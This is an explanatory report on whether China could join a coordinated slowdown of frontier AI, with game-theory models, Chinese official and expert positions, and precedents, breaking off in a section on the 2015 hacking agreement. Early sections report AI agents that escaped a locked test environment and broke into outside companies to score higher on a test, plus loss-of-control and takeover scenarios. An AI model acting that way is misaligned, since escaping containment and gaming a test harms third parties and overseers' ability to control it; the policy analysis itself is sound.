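# Could China join a coordinated slowdown of AI, and what could be done about states that stay outside?

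## What a coordinated slowdown would mean and why it needs China

A coordinated slowdown of artificial intelligence (AI) is an agreement between states to limit how fast their companies and laboratories develop the most capable AI systems. A mild version would let capabilities keep growing more slowly, while the most extreme version, a pause, would stop their growth for a time. No group of states has signed such an agreement, but during 2026 the idea spread from campaigners and academics to the heads of the largest American AI companies, and the debate soon centered on China.

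The systems at issue are frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Advocates of a slowdown worry mostly about later systems, including superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as in its White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but slowdown proposals use the word in the older, narrower sense.) Superintelligence might be reached through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. Advocates fear that this loop could produce systems faster than people can test and understand them, and end in loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system.

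### The calls of 2026

Demands to stop or slow AI go back at least to an open letter of 2023. In an October 2025 letter, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) described the letter in its newsletter. The companies building frontier models mostly did not support such demands.

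Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts the events of 2026 that moved them. In April Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that an unreleased model had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for nearly two decades. On 4 June the company reported that Claude now wrote more than 80% of its internal code, and called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing. On 21 July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

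A week later, staff of the leading laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a three-paragraph statement. An early count found 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more than 1,200 on 29 July, and Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who also signed, later gave a figure of about 1,337 in *Import AI 467*. The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and regulatory means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. As The Decoder pointed out, the statement asks only for the ability to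 slow down if necessary, not for a stop or a pause, and its signatories disagree among themselves. The statement does not define "pace". One reading, from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, is to moderate when AI systems above a specified level of capability are created in a given jurisdiction.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must start slowing the rate at which they improve their models now. He wrote that recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry over the summer, and that the July break-in showed what a swarm of badly aligned agents would attempt. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. The 2023 proposal had made little sense to him because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones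 of that time. With current models, he argued, an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take the time to make them safe and let outside evaluators confirm it.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the other chiefs followed within hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at half past twelve, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction that evening but said the details needed work. Altman had already said in July that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, Axios reported. In September he added that the matter had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks, according to *Elon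 Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call* (Gupta, 2026).

They had agreed on slowing down but not on how much, and none of the three who answered Amodei named a rate, a ceiling or a date. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they did not, the episode was a bid to capture their regulators or an election-season stunt. Researchers outside the companies have been more specific. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" would delay superintelligence to about 2040 through a verified deal between the United States and China, and a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would halt work towards it.

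In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that safe development is possible. In early December he said he would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). Such a freeze would remove his first objection but not the other two, so his position has shifted somewhat, and his support now depends mainly on China's participation.

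### Why China decides so much

Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes an argument he keeps hearing from people who work on AI safety. They say that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it cannot do so unless China also slows down. They believe China will not, so they conclude that America cannot slow down. Thompson adds that many of them first admit that they are not experts on China.

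The second step depends on how few countries are in the race. Companies in the United States and China are far ahead of all others in frontier models, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* puts the number of frontier laboratories in the two countries at about two dozen. An agreement between two governments could therefore cover nearly every developer that matters at present, while most arms control and climate treaties need far more parties. But if either government refused, no third country's restraint would make up for it.

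Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones; beyond that, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. If the lead is eight months, American developers could spend a total of eight months on extra safety work, either at once or spread over several models, and would then have no lead left. They could regain it only if they sped up again or China slowed too. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, so a lead of less than a year is too short, and the rest of the time has to come from an agreement.

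mtslive argues in *America First* that the United States could slow down alone, because only one country can currently produce a frontier model and the case for global coordination assumes China would otherwise overtake it. If Chinese developers could not overtake a slower America, China's consent would matter much less. How far behind they are, and whether they would keep advancing if the American frontier stood still, therefore affect both whether a deal is needed and whether China would want one.

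The other reason China matters so much is hardware. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI. Specialised chips supply it, and engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single elementary calculation. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and are busy 40% of the time, perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a hundred days. Half as many chips reach the same total in two hundred days. A treaty capping the size of a training run would therefore restrain developers differently from one capping the number of chips, but either would need someone to know where the chips are.

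Firms in the United States design most of the advanced AI chips. These include Nvidia, the largest, as well as AMD and Google, all based in California. They outsource manufacturing, mainly to TSMC, whose most advanced factories are in Taiwan. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The high-speed memory used with the processors comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. China has a separate, weaker supply chain. Huawei, in Shenzhen, designs AI chips, and SMIC, in Shanghai, makes them without extreme-ultraviolet machines, which the Dutch government does not let ASML sell to China.

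Since October 2022 the United States has used this position to restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, tightening and loosening the rules several times. Anthropic wants tighter rules, and has a commercial interest in them because it competes with Chinese laboratories. In the same September essay that proposed coordination with authoritarian governments, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). China's state-backed Global Times promptly called the essay a "Cold War playbook". An American offer to slow down together therefore reaches Beijing alongside a policy of holding China back, and Chinese officials have to judge which one reflects American intentions.

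### Two ways to describe the race

A simple model from game theory shows what the disagreement is about. In it, each government chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, either to slow its AI development or to race. The numbers below rate how good each outcome is for each side. They are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows | US 4, China 4 | US 1, China 3 |
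| United States races | US 3, China 1 | US 2, China 2 |

Here both governments like a joint slowdown best, so it scores 4. Racing alone scores 3, because it brings an advantage but leaves the racer with a dangerous technology built in a hurry. Let *p* be the probability that the other side slows. Slowing then scores 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, on average, and racing scores 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. These are equal when *p* is one half, so a government does better by slowing only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to slow. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or assurance game. Two governments that both want the slowdown can still end up racing because neither trusts the other enough.

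Now change a single number, and let racing alone pay 5.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows | US 4, China 4 | US 1, China 5 |
| United States races | US 5, China 1 | US 2, China 2 |

Slowing is still worth 1 + 3*p*, but racing is now worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is one point more whatever the other side does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both governments race and get 2, though both would prefer the 4 they would get by slowing together. Trust does not help, because a government certain that the other would slow down would gain by racing.

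If racing alone has a payoff of *x* and the other payoffs stay the same, slowing becomes the better choice once *p*, the probability that the other side slows, reaches 1/(5 − *x*). When *x* is 3.5, *p* has to be at least two-thirds. When *x* is 4, the other side has to be certain to slow, and above 4 no probability is high enough.

Much of the dispute over China is about which table describes the two governments, and public statements settle it less often than they seem to. Axios called this a classic prisoner's dilemma because everyone might be safer slowing together while anyone who slows alone risks defeat, but that is true in both tables. The tables differ in whether a government would slow if it knew for certain that the other had. Amodei's December condition implies that it would. So does the view of Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the risks of AI, that "mutual slowing"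 should be easy once Chinese developers see the same dangers. President Trump sounds more like the second table, in which a government would not slow. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters on 13 September, according to India Today's *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026).

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma is real but that he doubts the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning lasting dominance over its rivals. He said nuclear security specialists find it hard to believe that such a country could simply disable another's arsenal. If he is right, racing alone is worth less than Trump's phrase implies, though it may still be worth more than 4 for ordinary commercial reasons. Axios reported that roughly 40%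 of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI. Fear of losing control makes racing less attractive, because a system that its makers cannot restrain threatens them first.

The tables also leave out that governments choose repeatedly and can respond to what they see the other do. If each side would respond to a breach by racing permanently, a joint slowdown can hold even with the second table's numbers, provided that each values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. This works only if breaches are detected quickly and there is a next round. There would be no next round if one side gained a decisive strategic advantage, so it matters a great deal whether such an advantage is possible. The two governments may also have different payoffs. If one would race regardless, the other has no reason to slow down, even if it would have preferred a joint slowdown.

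People often treat two questions as one: whether China would join a slowdown and comply with it, and what the members of an agreement should do about the states outside it. The second question would remain even if China joined, because other countries can also buy chips and hire researchers. If China refused, the remaining states would still have to choose between going ahead without it, making it a better offer, applying pressure and giving up.

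## The case that China would join

People who expect China to join a slowdown generally think it would act for its own reasons, not out of trust in the United States. They think some of those reasons would hold even if Washington offered nothing.

### A party that prizes control

The boldest version of this argument comes from Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute. He holds that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a type of AI that would match or surpass human cognitive abilities, will lose control of it, so the winner of the race gains nothing. He told Euronews (2024) that the contest is "just a suicide race", and he expects the US and Chinese governments to step in before it ends, according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI* (2024). The Chinese Communist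 Party tolerates no rival for power inside China, and an AGI it could not switch off would be one. The party would therefore have reason to stop Chinese companies from building one, whatever the United States did. "The U.S. doesn't need to convince China to not build AGI," Tegmark said in CNBC's *China’s AI balancing act* (2024).

If he is right, the incentives favor slowing much more than in the stag hunt described earlier, where racing alone scored 3. Racing alone might score only 1, because the racer ends up with a system that nobody controls. If the other scores stay the same, a government does better by slowing once it thinks the other government is more than 25% likely to slow, down from 50% in the earlier game.

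Tegmark supports the argument with a story he heard from Elon Musk. Tegmark says that in early 2023 Musk warned Chinese officials at a "high level meeting" that if AGI arrived, the superintelligence, not the Party, would control China. He says some of the officials had never thought of this and reacted strongly, and that China issued its first AI regulations within a month. CNBC got no confirmation from Beijing. Musk told a similar story in 2023, although Butts reported in *Elon Musk says China is ‘on team humanity’* that the warning came during a visit that May. According to TechSpot, Musk thought the warning had worked because "no government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence", and he admitted to having "some vested interests in China", where Tesla has a large factory.

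The sequel to the story does not hold up well. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) records Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and on deepfakes in 2022. The generative AI rules that China completed in July 2023 were looser than the draft because leaders wanted economic growth after the pandemic lockdowns. The safety checks in those rules dealt mostly with politically sensitive content. The anecdote is at most evidence that somebody made the argument to Chinese officials.

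The Party does prize control, but so far it has mainly sought control over information. California requires AI companies to plan for a system that exceeds human control, while Chinese rules concentrate on information and data protection, as Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment explained in The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). Control also competes with growth. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Chinese AI policy since 2017 as alternating between the two as leaders' views of China's technology and economy change. The loosening of 2023 fits that pattern and counts against the argument that control always comes first.

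An older reply accepts the danger but draws the opposite conclusion. South China Morning Post's *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* recalls a chatbot that vanished from a Chinese platform after it was asked what the Chinese dream is and answered "To live in America". Even so, the article argues that Beijing had to compete for superintelligence, at the risk of unleashing something it could not control, because the Americans were in the same race. Tegmark's argument works only on leaders who believe both that AGI is coming and that they could not control it. Official Chinese texts are better evidence of whether China's leaders believe this than Musk's recollections.

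### Years of asking for rules

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a short memo of quotations issued in July 2026, gathers public evidence that China wants to cooperate. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wrote the draft treaty to halt work towards superintelligence. In 2023 China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that mankind must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". The same year China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety alongside the United States, and its foreign ministry supported talks on an international institution to govern AI. President Xi Jinping agreed with Joe Biden in 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, and in July 2026 he called for measures to "forestall loss of control". In October MIRI added a passage on recursive self-improvement from China's main standards body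 for AI.

China's record is fairly steady, unlike that of the United States. Singer and colleagues note that President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025, and that Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit a few weeks later that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

MIRI presents the quotations as showing a "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". But MIRI advocates a treaty, and it chose statements that favor one and included none that point the other way. It did later tone down one claim. In July it introduced Xi's remark as a warning that AI could escape human control, but the October text gives only the quotation.

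The larger difficulty is that hardly anything in the memo concerns the speed of development. The officials ask for frameworks, institutions, monitoring and emergency response. A government can want all of these and still want its companies to develop AI as fast as they can. The only call for a pause in the memo is the 2023 open letter, which a scientist, Zeng Yi, signed in his own name.

China's diplomacy on AI governance also includes spreading the technology. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, note that China's international efforts increasingly center on getting AI into other countries' economies, and judge that safety comes second to development both at home and abroad. Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, interprets Xi's appearance at the July conference as a bid for global leadership. Others doubt that China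 would be a constructive leader. Edgerton reported that when Musk praised Beijing's interest in an international framework in 2023, US Representative Mike Gallagher questioned whether China had ever played such a role in existing global institutions.

A wish to lead could explain the Chinese statements even if China does not fear AI. That wish might also bring China into an agreement, if China helped write it. Chinese experts who favor cooperation tend to be careful about what they propose. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing, whom MIRI quotes on existential risk, argued in September for practical safety work but assumed that competition would continue (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

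### Scientists with access to government

Some of the starkest warnings about AI in China come from people the government consults or honors. Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xi has sent him a public letter of praise. At a Shanghai conference in 2024 he described advanced AI as a new species many times more powerful than humans. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired the advisory body whose 2021 ethical norms called for AI to remain under human control. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on a national committee for AI governance and has told the UN Security Council that AI poses a risk of human extinction.

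Concern about losing control of AI has probably reached the top of the Party. Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, and that summer he warned that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control, according to *Special Edition*, a report by the Beijing AI safety organization Concordia AI.

Zeng has also argued for restraint. In late April 2026, he and Xue joined a Capitol Hill discussion by video at Senator Bernie Sanders's invitation. According to the transcript accompanying Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng said that he, Xue and Tegmark had all backed the statement against superintelligence, and that nobody yet had a practical way to keep a superintelligent system safe enough.

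Zeng had made the case in China in February, in an interview with Peng Fei, a commentator for People's Daily, the Party's newspaper. The excerpts in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) come closer than anything else in state media to arguing for going slower. Zeng said that training models on human feedback, the usual way of giving them human values, would probably not work on superintelligence. He said that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent its reckless development while there are no rules. He concluded that it is "better to slow down a bit" and make the technology safe first than to chase fast results and risk an irreversible disaster.

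Zeng named no rate, period or treaty, and "a bit" does not commit anyone to much. China Daily noted that the views were not necessarily its own. But a Party commentator asked the question and a state newspaper printed the answer, so Chinese experts can evidently say this much in public. Xue came close to saying the same in a People's Daily interview at the end of July, translated by Pekingnology (2026). He called loss of control the most concerning category of AI risk and said more and more people in the industry were asking whether it was time to pause. Asked whether a pause could work, Xue did not answer directly, but he talked about AI that improves itself without human engineers and agreed that this was a stage "that must be avoided".

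It is hard for outsiders to know how seriously to take such remarks. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains that experts in China generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines, and that a prominent expert will sometimes repeat a message on instruction. Where the leadership has not settled on a position, experts can speak fairly freely. Some may talk about AI safety mainly to appear farsighted. They are unlikely to be performing for foreigners, though, because most of the remarks Logogram examined were in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many came from speeches to purely Chinese audiences. AI safety also seems to interest readers in China. When Amodei published an essay in January on the dangers of AI, an influential WeChat account ran a faithful and admiring summary the next day, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety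 Discourse* (2026).

People who are sincerely alarmed about AI do not always want to delay it. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. By 2025 he was saying that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, calls the risk from superintelligence existential and proposes ethical contracts between humans and machines. Zeng told Sanders that he was not against powerful AI, and he hopes for a superintelligence that is "super altruistic".

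### The safety association

Yao, Xue and Zeng are among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who publicly champions the association, presents it as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes that the British and American governments announced in 2023. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy linked to the industry ministry.

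CnAISDA represents China in talks with foreign institutes and advises the government. It does not test models itself, although some of its members do, and it imposes no binding requirements on developers. In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues could find no dedicated staff, research team or budget, whereas the British institute had started with more than 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year. The association's website was only in English. Its Chinese name, unlike its English one, puts development before safety. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, has confirmed that the government backs it, but Singer and colleagues suspect that the government mostly wants a seat in global discussions. CnAISDA was still mainly a convener in July 2026, when it gathered more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants for a closed meeting in Shanghai. At the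 meeting, Yao listed "long-horizon loss of control" among the main risks of frontier AI, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance.

Companies have so far made only voluntary promises. Seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024. A few had also signed international commitments drawn up in Seoul that year. Elmgren and colleagues found that none of those few had fulfilled the Seoul commitments by October 2025, though compliance elsewhere was patchy as well. Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules rather than a research priority of their own, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

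CnAISDA therefore gives foreign governments somebody to talk to about a slowdown, but it could not order or verify one, so its scientists would have to persuade the officials who can. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* finds that joint research on AI safety has continued through the political freeze between the two countries but rarely reaches policymakers.

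### What the country behind would gain

China could also have reason to join even if it did not fear AI. Suppose the United States is ahead and would stay ahead if both countries kept racing. An agreement that held both to the same limit would remove that lead, and China would give up only a race it would probably have lost. China would gain nothing from a limit that American companies could quietly break, so it would have its own reason to want inspections.

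How much China would gain depends on where the ceiling is set. Chinese developers could catch up under a ceiling higher than anything either country has built. A freeze at present levels would keep them behind for as long as it lasted, and Beijing might see little difference between that and the existing chip restrictions. Asia Society's Chinese contacts at the July conference named export controls and American trade blacklists as their main grievance, and most often asked for removal from the lists as a sign of goodwill.

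However, a country that is behind gives up little by slowing down, so an offer from China to do so reveals little about its motives. A government that feared superintelligence would make the offer, and so would one that merely wanted time to catch up. The two would behave differently only once China had caught up, when the government that wanted time would no longer have a reason to comply. Much therefore depends on how far behind China is, which is disputed.

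### The climate precedent

China has reversed its position on a global risk before. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) describes how China for years treated climate change as mostly other countries' problem. It helped found the UN's scientific panel on climate in 1988 but resisted binding commitments. Its power grid could not keep up with its factories, and peak demand often exceeded supply by 10 to 20%. In 2007 President Hu Jintao argued that rich countries should cut emissions first, since developing countries had to prioritize growth and living standards. Some Chinese commentators wrote of a Western "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold China back. The Global Times wrote about Amodei's essay in similar terms.

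In Chan's account, the change came when Chinese leaders began to see climate change as a threat to China. Twelve government agencies studied its effects for four years and reported in 2006 that it was already endangering the country's food supply and ecosystems. In 2011 clean technology became a core part of the national five-year plan, and talk of a conspiracy died away, perhaps partly because of censorship. Chan thinks Chinese policymakers would likewise have to see AI safety as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. He says they do not expect superintelligence soon, but they could still worry about cyberattacks, biological risks and runaway systems. If he is right, a Chinese assessment of the risks AI poses to China might persuade them more than American appeals would.

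The parallel with climate policy is weaker for signing an agreement. *An Accidental Climate Revolution* (Ding and Seligsohn, 2026) points out that China installs more wind and solar power each year than the rest of the world combined, yet made only a modest pledge at the last UN climate summit and resisted stronger language in the final text. A former negotiator explained that the Chinese prefer "to be neither the leader nor the laggard". China has acted on climate change much more by building things it could use and sell than by accepting limits. A slowdown of AI would consist almost entirely of limits, with no new industry to make up for them. Chan partly answers this by arguing that energy security alone cannot explain why China is moving away from coal, which it has in abundance, or working to cut emissions from steel and cement.

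Public opinion gives Chinese leaders little reason to hurry into a slowdown. More than 85% of Chinese respondents think AI does more good than harm, compared with less than 45% of Americans, according to Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*. That may not matter much, because the shift in China's climate policy that Chan describes began with a government study. Time is the bigger problem. The Chinese climate assessment came eighteen years after the UN panel was founded, and the 2011 plan came five years after that, while Amodei puts the timescale of the danger from AI in months. But Singer and colleagues think a major AI incident could quickly turn official attention from promoting innovation back to managing risk, and that an incident at a Chinese laboratory would worry the leadership more than one at a foreign laboratory.

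## The case that China would refuse or cheat

Skeptics argue that Beijing would refuse to slow down, or that it would sign an agreement and then break it. These claims are in some tension, because a government that expected to cheat without being caught would want to sign, so that its rivals would slow down while it did not. Cheating would also do the United States much more harm than refusal. Washington would know about a refusal at once and would lose only the time spent negotiating, but it might not discover cheating until American companies had lost their lead.

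### Beijing's answer in September

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay appeared, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about it. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. He called on all parties to promote "the open and inclusive development of AI", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

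Most commentators took this as a rejection of a slowdown, although Guo did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did. He complained about confrontation, and the essay had given him grounds to. BNN Bloomberg's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) notes that Amodei had warned of "grave danger" to America and everyone else if China took the lead.

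State media explained the objection more fully in the Global Times commentary that called the essay a Cold War script. The commentary also ran in Beijing Daily as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), or roughly "Taking aim at China's AI". It says that under Amodei's plan, the United States would first choke off China's technology to widen the gap, and only then negotiate a joint slowdown, with conditions. The first stage would ban the sale to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, crack down on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and better protect models against theft. The commentary compares all this to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that excludes China and was formed to secure the supply of chips.

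That summary is hostile, but it has some basis. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Amodei could reply that the lead makes the extra safety work possible, but a Chinese official has no obvious reason to be reassured by that.

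Even a slowdown that treated both countries alike could favor the leader. Suppose Chinese developers are eight months behind and both countries agree to work at half speed. The Chinese would then need sixteen months, instead of eight, to reach the level the Americans are at today, even though the gap in capability would stay the same. This objection applies to a speed limit, which Amodei proposed, but not to a fixed ceiling high enough for China to catch up under it.

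Chinese critics also suspect a commercial motive. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who favors practical safety work with the United States, told the Global Times that Anthropic faces growing competition from Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and wants to protect its advantage. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) quotes Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong, who called the essay "self-serving editorializing" published just as the Chinese were closing the gap. Anthropic does have a commercial interest, which is a reason to check Amodei's claims about the danger but does not show that they are wrong.

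The distrust extends to Chinese engineers. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Liu specializes in the low-level code that runs on AI chips, and he expects AI to write it as well as he does within a year. He writes that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because other companies' models would end his career even if he stopped. This is the reasoning of the prisoner's dilemma, and Liu follows it even though he dislikes the race. He also does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI widely, and especially does not want Anthropic to control it. Even people like him who share some of the fears behind a slowdown would be harder to persuade if those two companies proposed it.

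### Growth, sovereignty and influence

A better offer might still fail if China's leaders think AI is too important to limit. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing will not put at risk after spending years narrowing the gap. China's latest Five-Year Plan makes using AI one of its main development strategies, and local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

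*AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026) argues on security grounds that independent AI capability is a matter of China's fundamental national interests. Li Yan works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank with links to the Ministry of State Security. Li was responding to Anthropic's handling of Mythos, the model whose hacking ability it disclosed in April. Citing the risk of misuse, Anthropic gave access only to selected users, among them the American and British governments and companies such as Amazon and Google. Li saw this as an "exclusive AI club". If Li's view is common in Beijing, American companies' caution may make China less willing to slow down, because when they withhold a dangerous model from the public, China doesn't have it either.

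Countries can agree to limit weapons they consider vital, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they capped their long-range nuclear missiles in the 1970s. But China expects AI to raise productivity and earn export revenue, which missiles did not do. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that China "does not need U.S. permission to accelerate or decelerate" its AI investments. Such independence would make it hard to agree on a joint timetable, though China could still slow down for its own reasons.

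Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that Beijing proposes international rules for AI because it wants to set the standards that other countries adopt. If they are right, China's long record of such proposals is weaker evidence of goodwill than optimists suggest. China's domestic rules cover what data developers may train on, what content models may produce and what reviews a company must pass before launching a service. If other governments copied these rules, Chinese companies would already comply, while American companies would face new costs and awkward political choices. Under these rules, safety also tends to mean the safety of the regime. One benchmark, from a think tank under the industry ministry, includes a category for politically sensitive content such as territorial claims.

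Wong and Fedasiuk are trying to persuade Washington to compete harder over standards. Their account fits Guo's call for open and inclusive development and China's initiatives in 2023, 2024 and 2025, which appealed to developing countries by promising them a share of the technology. It fits the scientists' statements less well. Wong and Fedasiuk count Xue Lan's and Zeng Yi's appearance on Bernie Sanders's panel as part of the campaign, but Zeng had already told a People's Daily commentator that it would be better to slow down a bit, a remark that would not help China win foreign markets.

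A government that wants influence might still join a slowdown to help write the rules. China would probably prefer an agreement that gave it a leading role and left the limits vague.

The September statements are weak evidence of how China would respond to a different offer, because they answered a proposal that came from a company, not a government, and that included chip controls. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer says the reaction probably reflects geopolitics more than a permanent position. He thinks it may change as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. The Global Times commentary itself concedes that fast progress has brought a danger of losing control and calls this a problem for all humanity.

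Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA said in September that Xi wanted a "serious dialogue" on the safety of frontier models but that any agreement was a long way off. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that by November the two governments had set up a dialogue on testing models and reporting serious incidents, with no commitment to slow down. Bessent, who announced the dialogue, said Americans should have "no illusions" about the two countries' differences, according to The Express Tribune's *US, China to cooperate on managing AI risks* (2026). China has agreed to discuss the risks, but nobody has yet tested how it would respond to a slowdown that came without new restrictions.

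### The American version

President Trump objects that slowing down would only help China. On 14 September he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and said that "the only one that is happy about it is China" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He also argued that restrictions on American companies would benefit only Chinese ones (TechSpot, 2026, *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*). Beijing, by contrast, treated the proposal that same day as a plot to hold China back.

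Trump is right that American companies could lose their lead by slowing down alone. But the proposal is for a joint slowdown, in which case his claim depends mostly on whether China would keep its word. Suppose the United States has the same eight-month lead as before, and both countries promise to work at half speed. China would gain nothing if it kept its promise, but if it secretly continued at full speed, it would gain half a month on the United States every month and catch up after sixteen months.

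The White House will hold back an American model if it thinks the danger is real, and it does not behave as if every delay were a victory for China. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the administration blocked two Anthropic models, though only for a couple of weeks, because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It used export control law because there was no law written for AI safety.

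The remaining question is whether China keeps agreements that restrict its companies. No past case closely matches AI. Two come nearest, one because it concerned technology and the United States, and the other because scientists measured the violation.

### The hacking agreement of 2015

In September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies. The deal did not cover ordinary spying. The two leaders signed no treaty and set up no inspections. Washington had pressured Beijing beforehand by charging five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014 and by threatening sanctions shortly before Xi's visit.

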